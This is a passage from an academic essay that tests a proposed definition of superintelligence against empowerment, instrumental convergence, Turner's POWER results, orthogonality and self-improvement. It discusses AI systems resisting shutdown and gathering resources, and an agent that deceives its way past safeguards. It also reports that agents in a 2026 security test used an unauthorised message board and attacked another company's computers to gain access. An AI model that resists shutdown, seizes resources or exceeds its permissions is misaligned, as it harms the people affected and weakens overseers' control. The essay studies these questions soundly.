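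An agent that does calculate its options can get them wrong. *Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. Suppose the delivery robot has the lift key but doesn't know that the lift exists. Counting only places, it has eight options objectively (3 bits) and five subjectively (2.32 bits). If it then discovers the lift, its subjective empowerment rises to 3 bits and its objective empowerment doesn't change. In *Active Inference*, subjective empowerment rises as an agent explores, even though the agent isn't trying to maximise it. Whether exploration "expands its options" depends on whether the proposed definition means objective or subjective empowerment.

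*Active Inference* also introduces true empowerment, which is based on what an agent can do given how it chooses its actions. An agent pursuing a goal restricts itself to actions that serve that goal, which reduces its true empowerment. An agent that takes the single best action in every situation has no true empowerment. The proposed definition requires a goal-directed process, so it can't sensibly use this measure.

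Objective empowerment avoids that problem, but the agent can only choose based on its beliefs. If the delivery robot wrongly believes that it can climb back up the step from the cellar, it will value the cellar at 2.32 bits instead of the true value of zero, and it may go in to look for a parcel.

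## When a goal calls for more options and when it calls for fewer

Empowerment and causal path entropy ignore an agent's goals, so they don't reflect whether it has a good reason to give up options, such as going into a cellar to deliver a parcel to someone there. Options belong in a definition of superintelligence because most goals are easier to reach with more of them, but the goals that call for fewer options matter just as much.

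### Means that many goals share

The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI system would tend to preserve itself, use resources efficiently, acquire more of them and find creative ways to reach its goals. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. According to the thesis, certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and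 more resources. For instance, an agent that is switched off can't work on its goal, and an agent whose goal is replaced will work on something else.

Bostrom also gives exceptions. A program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one computer. An agent may adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, if this lets others trust it. An agent with access to reliable experts may need little knowledge of its own. The sea squirt larva even gives up abilities it already has. It swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

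Even an agent with a limited goal may keep finding uses for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check raises the probability of success by less than the one before, but if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

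Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return helps people with many of their goals, but nobody has a drive to do it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects to "goal" as well. A system that maximises a utility function has no other goal, so it gathers resources or information only when it expects this to raise utility. Hibbard therefore calls these behaviours "unintended instrumental actions". This matters for the proposed definition because a system with a separate drive towards options would collect them even when they were useless to it.

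### An Othello program that learned to value moves

In 1980 Hibbard wrote a program to play Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares. The program judged a position by calculating several features, multiplying each by a coefficient and adding the results. It learned the coefficients itself, so a feature with no effect on winning would end up with a coefficient of zero.

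Hibbard then added a feature equal to the number of moves available to the program minus the number available to its opponent. The program improved greatly, and after that nobody in his university department could beat it. People who played it often had only one or two legal moves.

The learning method gave the feature its coefficient because the feature helped the program win, and under different rules the same method could have reduced that coefficient to zero. The feature also compared the program's options with its opponent's, so having more options did not always raise its value. Suppose one move would leave the program with ten possible moves and its opponent with twelve, while another would leave it with five and its opponent with one. The feature is −2 in the first position and 4 in the second, so it favours the move that leaves the program with half as many options. Every disc also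 uses up a square, and once the moves run out, the disc count alone decides the winner.

### POWER: an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, make the phrase "a wide range of goals" exact by averaging over goals. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number, and at each step the agent receives the reward of the state it is in. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount. The optimal value V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. Turner and colleagues then define

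POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state. The discounted total could grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor (1 − γ)/γ converts it into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. If it can visit the other state but must come straight back each time, POWER with γ = 0.9 is about 0.59. Empowerment is one bit in both of the last two cases, since the agent can always choose to finish in either state.

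For a patient agent, whose γ is close to 1, only irreversible moves change POWER by much. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. Suppose the delivery robot in the charging room can pick up the lift key, or put it back, in one step. Picking it up raises the number of reachable places from five to eight, but with γ = 0.99 it changes POWER by at most 0.01, because the robot could have taken the key at any time. Rolling into the cellar can lower POWER by far more, because the robot can't undo it.

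This creates a difficulty for the phrase "expands its options". If nothing is left to chance, anything an agent can reach after an action was already within its reach before, because it could take that action. Over a long enough horizon, its choices can therefore preserve or reduce its options but never add to them. They can add options only through luck, or when the count covers just what the agent can reach within a short horizon, as the count of places does. Turner and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

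### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors and can't come back through either. The left door leads to a choice among three final outcomes, and the right door leads to only one. The agent cares only about the values its goal assigns to these four outcomes. We draw each value independently, again with all numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the left door, so the left door is the best choice for three quarters of goals. For the other quarter, the best choice is the right door, even though it leaves the agent with only one outcome. POWER is 3/4 behind the left door and 1/2 behind the right, whichever goal the agent actually has.

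The table shows how well four ways of behaving do on average.

| Behaviour | Average value obtained |
|---|---|
| Go to the best of the four outcomes | 0.80 |
| Always go left, then take the best of three | 0.75 |
| Always go right | 0.50 |
| Go left and never choose an outcome | 0 |

Always going left is a good rule for an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. An agent that does know its goal loses 0.05 on average by following it. All of this loss comes from the quarter of goals for which the right-hand door is better, where the average loss is 0.2. Adding outcomes on the left makes these goals rarer but doesn't eliminate them. With 99 outcomes on the left, the right-hand door is still best for one goal in a hundred.

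The figure of three quarters also depends on the values being independent. Suppose the three outcomes on the left are three shelves in one cupboard, and the agent doesn't care which shelf a parcel ends up on. The three values are then always equal, so the left door is best for only half of all goals.

The general theorem doesn't assume independence, but its conclusion is weaker. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it in two parts. The theorem applies when the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, so that we can relabel states to make every future in the smaller set also appear in the larger one. The left room contains a copy of the right room in this sense. Under the first part, whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning those rewards among the states give the state with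 the larger set more POWER as give it less. The second part is the same result for which action is optimal, provided that the agent has no other route into either region.

Suppose an agent values the four outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 18 put the 4 behind the left door and six put it behind the right. "Most" in the theorem refers to a count of this kind. An agent whose goal is one of the six should still go right.

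### Using options up

In the hall, the agent can reach four outcomes. Behind the left door it can reach three, and after choosing one it has no further choice. An agent that plays perfectly therefore loses options at every step. If "expands its options" means having more options than before, the agent never meets the third condition of the proposed definition. If it means choosing the door that leaves more options, the agents that go left meet the condition, but the quarter that rightly go right do not.

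An agent that only collected options would go left and then wait, because choosing any outcome would rule out the other two. The robot that gathers every key and delivers nothing has the same fault. Options usually matter as a means to an end, like savings that someone must eventually spend to buy a house.

How long an agent should keep collecting options depends on its patience. Suppose the delivery robot has enough charge either to deliver one parcel now or to fetch the lift key and deliver three parcels five steps later. Fetching the key is worth 3γ⁵ parcels, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 this is 1.77, so the robot should fetch the key. With γ = 0.7 it is only 0.50, so the robot should deliver the one parcel now. The robot plans perfectly in both cases, but it ends up with fewer places to go when it is less patient. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent with γ =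 0 considers only the reward of the next state. If all states' rewards come from the same distribution, such an agent is as likely to prefer a step towards few options as a step towards many.

The goal of dying as quickly as possible goes further, since achieving it leaves no options at all. An agent with this goal that stands next to its own off switch only has to press it. If the switch is behind a locked door, the agent first needs a key, so it has to gain an option before it can give up the rest. If engineers had surrounded the switch with elaborate safeguards, reaching it might take money, deception and years of research, and until the last step the agent might look like one that wanted to live.

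Goals that call for fewer options barely weaken the instrumental convergence thesis, which covers a wide range of goals but not all of them. They are a more serious problem for the proposed definition, because a single extremely capable agent that wants to shut down, and succeeds, is enough to show that superintelligence doesn't require expanding one's options.

### From keeping options open to taking control

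Turner and colleagues apply their results to AI systems that people might want to switch off. Programmers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. That state offers very few futures, so the agent does better by staying on under most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

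Thorstad argues that a large gap separates these results from the claim that AI systems would seek control over humanity. He distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

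Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an agent may find power useful but be unwilling to use every available means to get it.

One of Thorstad's objections is that the results on shutdown don't show why a system would try to disempower people. Resistance to shutdown only explains why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying. POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales. Thorstad adds that an agent can favour keeping options open without trying to have as many as possible. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

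Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent might count sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step, but it can never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going in. If real agents would go in, engineers could remove the danger by providing a Dreamland. But if they would stay out because the harmless states are all much the same to them, then the number of states is little help in predicting what they will do.

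This is a good objection to counting states, and the three shelves show the same problem on a smaller scale. It is less effective against a more modest argument for the same worry, which depends on the goals people actually give to machines, not on a count of states. People build agents to deliver parcels, write software and run businesses, and an agent that is switched off or counting sheep can do none of these.

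Thorstad's remaining objection is that reassigning an agent's rewards doesn't show that the agent could easily have had the reassigned values. He describes an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states in one room at 2 and two in another room at 1, so it prefers to shut down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state can produce an agent that prefers one of the rooms. Thorstad himself values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and finds it implausible that the two values could easily have been swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal.

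He is right that a proportion of reassignments isn't a probability. To get a probability, we would need to know how training produces goals. Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal policies to trained systems for later work.

Thorstad's optimism about training has weaker support. As part of his evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A reply in a conversation doesn't tell us much about how a system behaves during a long task. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents in a security test communicated through an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might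 be generally useful, without a specific plan for using it to cheat. This behaviour is evidence for Goal Pursuit, but it is far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

### Defining intelligence by the shared means

One informal proposal defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. The words "tends to" allow for an intelligent agent that fails through bad luck. The proposal is meant to avoid a fixed reward of the kind that Legg and Hutter's formula uses. The number of staples a machine makes is a poor measure of its intelligence if its goal is to make paperclips. But a paperclip maker and a staple maker would both need energy, materials and knowledge, so we can compare how well they obtain these without deciding which product is better.

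Under this definition, however, an agent's goal affects how intelligent it is. The supporter of the proposal accepts that a very impatient agent would be less intelligent, because it would neglect to build up energy, and that an agent trying to die as fast as possible would also do badly. This is hard to accept for the delivery robot. If an engineer changes only γ, from 0.9 to 0.7, the robot stops fetching the key, even though its map and planning method are as good as before. The agent that correctly chooses the right-hand door would also be rated less intelligent for doing so.

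A commenter made a different objection, that convergent goals matter only in games with more than one turn, because resources are useful for preparing later moves. An agent can also show intelligence in a single-turn task, such as answering a mathematical question, where it has nothing to prepare for. On this view, the claim that intelligent agents pursue resources in longer games is a theorem to prove, not part of what "intelligence" means.

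The reply was that longer games matter more, since inventing a new technology takes many steps. That may be a good reason to test agents on long tasks, but it doesn't fix the definition. Solving single problems, however brilliantly, still wouldn't count toward an agent's intelligence.

Another commenter suggested defining intelligence by how many different goals a system could reach if it adopted them. This measures ability instead of behaviour, so it wouldn't penalise the impatient robot. But a paperclip maker never tries to bring about a world without paperclips. To ask whether it could, we have to imagine giving it a new goal and keeping everything else the same, which makes sense only if its goal can be separated from the rest of it.

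### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom defends a similar separation in his orthogonality thesis, which is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could therefore care only about calculating the decimals of pi.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning. Bostrom argues that even if there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever is needed to understand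 them.

Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His claim is also only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easy it would be to build a machine with a particular goal.

Whether the proposed definition contradicts the orthogonality thesis depends on what its clause about options requires:

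- The system might have to want options for their own sake. The definition would then build in a final goal, and a machine that cared only about pi could never be a superintelligence.
- The system's choices might have to expand its options, whatever it wants. This would rule out only the goals that call for fewer options, but the two doors show that there may be many of those.
- The system might only have to be able to expand its options when its goal calls for it. This is compatible with the thesis, though it departs from the wording of the definition, which refers to the choices a process makes and not to those it could make.

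Any contradiction between this definition and Bostrom's thesis would be partly a matter of words. Two machines could be identical except that one has the goal of calculating pi and the other has the goal of shutting down. We could call only the first a superintelligence, but the second would be just as good at planning. Bostrom's thesis is about that skill, so a choice of label can't refute it. Refuting it would take an argument that very capable planners can't have certain goals, or can't keep them.

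### Land's case for growth as the goal

The philosopher Nick Land offers such an argument. In a post quoted by the blogger Malcolm Pollack in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land claims that Omohundro's drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Terminal values are final goals, and hypertrophy is excessive growth. On this account, loyalty and love began as means of survival and reproduction and grew until people valued them for themselves.

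Land considers intelligence the most important of the drives. He argues that a system devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves an outside purpose. He concludes that growth in intelligence is the real goal, and that designers who try to tie a superintelligence to paperclips or human welfare have misunderstood what intelligence is.

Land also reworks a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he opposes killing and knows that the pill would lead him to kill. In Land's version, the pill greatly increases Gandhi's intelligence but may change his values in ways that he could foresee only after taking it. Refusing means trusting something else more than intelligence. Anyone who argues for refusing has to rely on thought to do so, and Land infers that only those in favour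 of taking the pill can think their position through without undermining it.

Pollack finds Land's history of values plausible but says Land can't know that nothing beyond nature provides purposes. If nothing does, Pollack adds, we are free to choose any goals we like, including the health and happiness of human societies. This second reply doesn't depend on religion. The origin of a value doesn't settle whether someone now holds it as a final goal. Evolution may explain why parents love their children, but parents don't love them as a means to something else. Land's own sentence allows for this by describing instrumental values that have become terminal.

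The argument from competition also has a gap, because Land's conclusion requires competition that never ends. A single agent or government that controlled everything could end it. Like a system that values intelligence for itself, a paperclip maker has reason to become more intelligent, since a more intelligent machine can make more paperclips later. Bostrom expects an agent with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence to place a very high value on improving its mind. Such an agent need not fall behind until it starts to spend resources on paperclips. If it has no serious rivals by then, it can spend them safely.

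Gandhi has other choices besides taking the pill or refusing it. He could look for a way to become more intelligent that was less likely to change his values, or first try to work out which changes he would regret. He may also refuse this pill because he has thought carefully about the risk, so refusing it doesn't require him to distrust thought.

Some writers who take a position between Land's and Bostrom's point out that people who think hard about ethics often give up some of their earlier views, so in practice learning can change what an agent wants. A defender of Land's view goes further, arguing that curiosity and the desire to think increase with intelligence, from mosquitoes to rats, chimpanzees and people. But these animals all evolved under similar pressures, so the pattern is weak evidence about machines that people design. The pattern is also compatible with many final goals,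 since people with the same education and ability still want very different things.

Another of Land's supporters argues that a universe full of paperclips would be worthless, while one of growing intelligence and complexity could keep creating new value. That may be a reason to hope a superintelligence would want to grow, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't want paperclips.

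## Whether superintelligence requires self-improvement

Land expects a superintelligence to want, above all, to become more intelligent. The second condition of the proposed definition requires a system to improve itself, regardless of what it wants. Self-improvement can mean several things, some of them ordinary.

### Four kinds of change

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels of change a program can make to itself. Self-modification changes the program's code without making it better at anything, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection by security software. Self-improvement makes the program better at its task, usually by adjusting parts of it to score higher on a fixed test. Recursive self-improvement also makes the program better at improving itself. Learning differs from all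 three, because a system can store new facts without altering its code.

The delivery robot could go through all four in a week.

| What the robot does overnight | Kind of change | Better at deliveries? | Better at improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records that the office is locked on Sundays | Learning | Yes | No |
| Renames every variable in its program | Self-modification | No | No |
| Tests variants of its route planner and keeps the fastest | Self-improvement | Yes | No |
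| Rewrites the program that produces the variants, so that it finds good ones sooner | Recursive self-improvement | Not yet | Yes |

A program can improve its own code and still soon stop getting better. Yampolskiy's example is a program that makes other programs run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would gain nothing. He also doesn't count improvements that come from adding resources as recursive. A system that buys more memory may do better, but it would have to invent a faster kind of memory for the improvement to count.

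In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the part that optimises from the part being optimised. Natural selection produced cats, but cats do not change how natural selection works. Rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sexual reproduction, did change how selection works. People have likewise invented science and technology without rewriting the structure of their brains. In both cases, a protected level does the optimising and stays almost the same while its products accumulate. A fully recursive system would have no protected level. The laws of physics would still be fixed, but they don't do the optimising. So for any system called self-improving, we can ask which part does the improving and whether the system can change that part.

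### What counts as better

A new version of a program that gives the same answers in half the time is clearly an improvement. It is harder to judge a new version that is better at poker but worse at chess. Yampolskiy argues that almost every change to a general-purpose system is a trade-off like this, and that we mainly want such a system to be more intelligent.

A system that makes itself more intelligent is a reasonable aim for an engineer, but defining superintelligence as such a system is circular, because we need to know what "more intelligent" means before we can apply the definition.

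We can avoid the circularity by measuring improvement against a goal. Yampolskiy reports a formal version by Mahoney, in which one program improves on another if it scores higher on the goal after the same running time. But "improves itself" then means only that the system becomes a better optimiser, so a program that gets better at a trivial task, such as counting sheep, qualifies. We could instead measure improvement by the options a system has, but then the second condition nearly repeats the third. With either measure, the condition describes how something we have already defined changes over time, so it can't help explain what intelligence is.

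A self-improving system also has to judge its own new versions. Yampolskiy considers this an obstacle, because the system would have to test for intelligence above its own level and nobody knows how to do that. How difficult this is depends on the goal. A chess program can compare itself with its successor by playing a hundred games against it, without understanding the winning moves, but there is no such contest for political judgement.

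### A machine that never changes

In *Characterizing the superintelligence which we are concerned about*, Fox imagines a machine that engineers build far above human level from the start, but that is "utterly incapable" of improving itself. Its program might be stored on chips that nothing can alter. The machine could design cures for diseases and outplan governments, yet work exactly the same way on its thousandth day as on its first. It meets Good's definition and Bostrom's but not the proposed one. If we would call it a superintelligence, as I think most people would, then superintelligence does not require self-improvement.

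A defender of the definition might reply that such a machine could improve itself if it had access to its own code. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion supports this. But the unalterable chips don't affect how well the machine thinks. If the engineers replaced them with ordinary ones, it could begin to meet the definition before becoming any more intelligent.

The machine might also build a separate, better machine. Whether this counts as self-improvement depends on what "self" means. Yampolskiy points out that repeated rewriting may replace most of a system's original code, so he suggests thinking of recursive improvement as one system creating a different system that serves the same goals better. By that definition, even the unalterable machine could qualify if it built such a successor.

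The proposed definition also excludes any system that has no room left to improve. Researchers have solved checkers, so a program that plays it perfectly cannot get better. AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, already has the highest possible score. Yampolskiy conjectures that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems of different designs will converge on a practical approximation of AIXI. A system that reached that point would stop being a superintelligence under the definition. We could reword the condition to require only that a system has improved itself in the past, but then a new copy of the system would not qualify, despite having the same abilities.

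Self-improvement isn't sufficient either. Fox's second case is an AI that improves itself but stops below human level. The program that speeds up its own code and the delivery robot both do this. A defender of the definition could require recursive self-improvement, which in theory escapes diminishing returns. But if "recursive" means that the gains keep growing, the defender has assumed the result self-improvement was meant to explain. If it means only that the system can work on its own methods of improvement, the gains may still run out.

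In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) explains why people tend to combine ability with improvement. We call children intelligent because of how well they learn, and experts intelligent because of how well they perform. The two are closely connected in people, but software routinely has ability without improvement, since developers can train a system and then release a fixed version that learns nothing more. Even in a person, we would still recognise a brilliant scientist's intelligence if an injury left them unable to form long-term memories.

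Drexler uses this distinction to criticise the standard definitions, which he says confuse learning with competence by defining superintelligence in terms of adult competence. The criticism seems only partly fair to Good, whose machine must surpass people at every intellectual activity, including learning a new subject. The distinction is a bigger problem for the proposed definition, which requires a system to keep changing and would therefore exclude a fixed version of it, however competent. Chollet's measure also rewards learning over finished skill, but it applies to intelligence in general and doesn't require a system to alter itself.

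### Research without a self-improver

Drexler also argues that AI research could advance rapidly without an agent that transforms itself, although it might produce one. This research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building tests, searching for network architectures and designing chips. Different programs could do these tasks, and none would have to be good at everything or rewrite its own code. If programs eventually did all of this work, progress could become as fast as in Good's intelligence explosion.

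He also thinks that separate development works better. Suppose a hundred delivery robots work in a hundred buildings. If each one tunes its own planner, it learns only from its own trips. A central service could train a better planner on data from all hundred, test it and reject it if it was faulty, before sending it to every robot. Yampolskiy reports a related suggestion by J. Storrs Hall that an AI would do better to earn money and buy improved hardware and software than to compete with companies such as Intel at making them.

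If a research system as a whole counts as self-improving even when none of its parts improves itself, then so does any industry that uses its own products to make better ones, and the definition would again include Intel. Yampolskiy calls improvement by a team of people and AI systems indirect, and doubts that it is self-improvement while the people stay the same.

Drexler's argument shows that very great abilities could arise without any program that rewrites itself, but it doesn't rule out someone building one. He expects such agents to become easier to build even as they become less useful, and he considers them potentially dangerous.

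### How quickly gains build on gains

Suppose now that a system does improve itself. How far it gets depends on how much each gain in ability helps to produce the next. A simple model is

dI/dt = c × I^p

I is the system's ability and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant c sets the initial pace. The exponent p sets how strongly present ability affects further growth, and p = 0 means it has no effect. If ability starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, the system starts by growing at 10% a year, whatever the value of p.

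| Exponent p | Formula for I after t years | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 0.1t | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 1 / (1 − 0.1t) | 1.11 | 2.00 | 10.00 | diverges |

With p = 2, ability grows without limit as year ten approaches. No physical machine could do this, so the model must break down before then, but the system would still change drastically in the final year. With p = 0.5, ability would take 20 years to reach 4. After one year the four systems are within about 1% of one another, so we could hardly tell from early results which case we were in.

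The word "self-improving" fits the last three rows equally well, and "recursive" doesn't clearly distinguish them either. With p = 0.5, the system's ability grows at a rate of 0.10 a year at the start and 0.15 a year by year ten, so it seems to be getting better at improving itself. As a percentage of its ability, though, its growth slows from 10% a year to 6.7%. Yampolskiy asks which of these two measures we should use, and the answer determines whether this system counts as recursively self-improving.

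Whether growth accelerates also depends on the scale used to measure ability. If we measured the same system by the square root of I, it would gain a steady 0.05 a year, with no acceleration. The divergence at p = 2 is harder to remove, because the square root of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Bostrom uses a more general model, in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power here means the effort that goes into improving the system (unlike Yudkowsky's measure in bits), and recalcitrance means how hard the system is to improve. Benthall (2015) considers two cases in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If the system's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth becomes exponential, as with p = 1. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two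 effects cancel out and growth approaches a constant rate, as with p = 0, so there is no explosion. Recalcitrance might grow because a system makes the easy improvements first and has to search longer for each later one.

Yudkowsky answers a similar objection with an example from evolution. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and it doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each equal step towards human intelligence. This is some evidence that recalcitrance didn't rise steeply over that range. It is much weaker evidence about the range above, and Yudkowsky himself thinks such analogies support qualitative predictions at best. He also accepts that a weak AI would fail to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

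### What a system can gain by rewriting itself

Benthall argues that recalcitrance is especially high for prediction, which helps with almost any goal. He models a predictor with Bayes' theorem:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(D) is the overall probability of the data. The result, P(H | D), is the probability of the hypothesis after the agent takes the data into account.

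The agent can improve in four ways. It can calculate the formula more accurately, until the result is exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from a better prior, but Benthall sees no intelligent way for the agent to revise its prior from inside, because the prior contains whatever the agent has not learned from data. Finally, it can get better data, which requires contact with the world.

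Suppose the delivery robot has to predict whether the lift will work tomorrow, and its only evidence is that the lift worked on six of the last ten days. A faster processor gives the same estimate sooner. To predict much more accurately, the robot has to inspect the motor or read the maintenance log.

A result by Mahoney, which Yampolskiy describes, supports the same conclusion. If each program in a sequence writes the next without outside help, the length of the shortest description of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. We can reproduce the thousandth program by running the first and counting up to the thousandth, and specifying the number 1,000 takes only about ten bits. Even a long series of self-improvements therefore adds very little information.

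But ability can grow a great deal without new information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, yet someone who has just learned them plays badly. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. In Benthall's terms, such gains come from more accurate and faster calculation. He is right that accuracy and speed both have upper limits, but a limit matters only to a system near it, and Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from the limits of computation. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes showing that an agent has improved on some measure from showing that it can now decide a question that was previously beyond its resources. The gains from self-play in chess are of the first kind.

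Benthall accepts that real systems can also collect data and acquire hardware, and says the outcome then depends on how hard these are to get. His argument is therefore strong against an intelligence explosion in an isolated system, but much weaker if the system is in a laboratory with sensors, money and an internet connection. He calls it "not a decisive argument", although he subtitled the paper as a refutation of Bostrom. The argument suggests that the second and third conditions of the proposed definition depend on each other, because in fields where calculation alone isn't enough, a system has to gain access to more of the world to keep improving.

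### Rewriting the goal

A system that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its own measure of success. Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that any sufficiently capable machine that people design will eventually do this and then stop working.

His example is a puzzle with eight numbered blocks in a 3 × 3 grid. The agent slides one block at a time into the empty space until the numbers are in order. Its utility is minus the number of steps taken, plus 100 if the blocks are in order. The puzzle starts two steps from the solution, so solving it gives a utility of 98. Then the agent discovers another action, which replaces its utility function with one that equals infinity in every state. This gives the agent the highest possible utility without moving a block. Menezes adds that protecting the function can't work, because a superintelligence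 could by definition defeat any protection that people devised.

If he is right, a system that keeps improving itself eventually stops being goal-directed, because it ranks all outcomes equally and has no better one to aim for. A system that met the second condition of the proposed definition without limit would therefore fail the first.

The comparison between infinity and 98 is weak because the numbers come from two different utility functions, and the agent has only the original one when it chooses. By that function, rewriting the goal in one step and leaving the blocks out of order is worth −1. An agent that chooses by the effect on the puzzle will therefore solve the puzzle, even if it is able to rewrite its goal. Bostrom expects agents to protect their final goals for the same reason.

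The argument works better against an agent that tries to maximise whatever number its program outputs, like the reward-seeker that Legg and Hutter compare to a drug user. Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving optimisers above a certain capacity will behave this way, so researchers disagree about how common such agents would be. Even such an agent wouldn't necessarily do nothing, because a constant utility function ranks inactivity no higher than any other behaviour.

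Menezes makes an exception for systems that evolve, because variants that stop trying to persist die out. A designed superintelligence might start an evolutionary process before it found a way to change its utility function. He concludes that protecting the function more effectively makes the machine more dangerous, since it gives evolution more time to start.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

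In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. Several groups have since built programs that edit much of their own code. Many are named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) uses a test to check whether a change helps.

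Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness with two simple tools. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes a change to its code.
3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

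After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from problems in real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Typical changes let the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or make several attempts and choose the best. The gains also carried over to a different language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

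Two successors did better with a newer model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform. In August 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system that also lets an agent compare its attempts at several tasks or study another agent's attempt at the same task.

| System | Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
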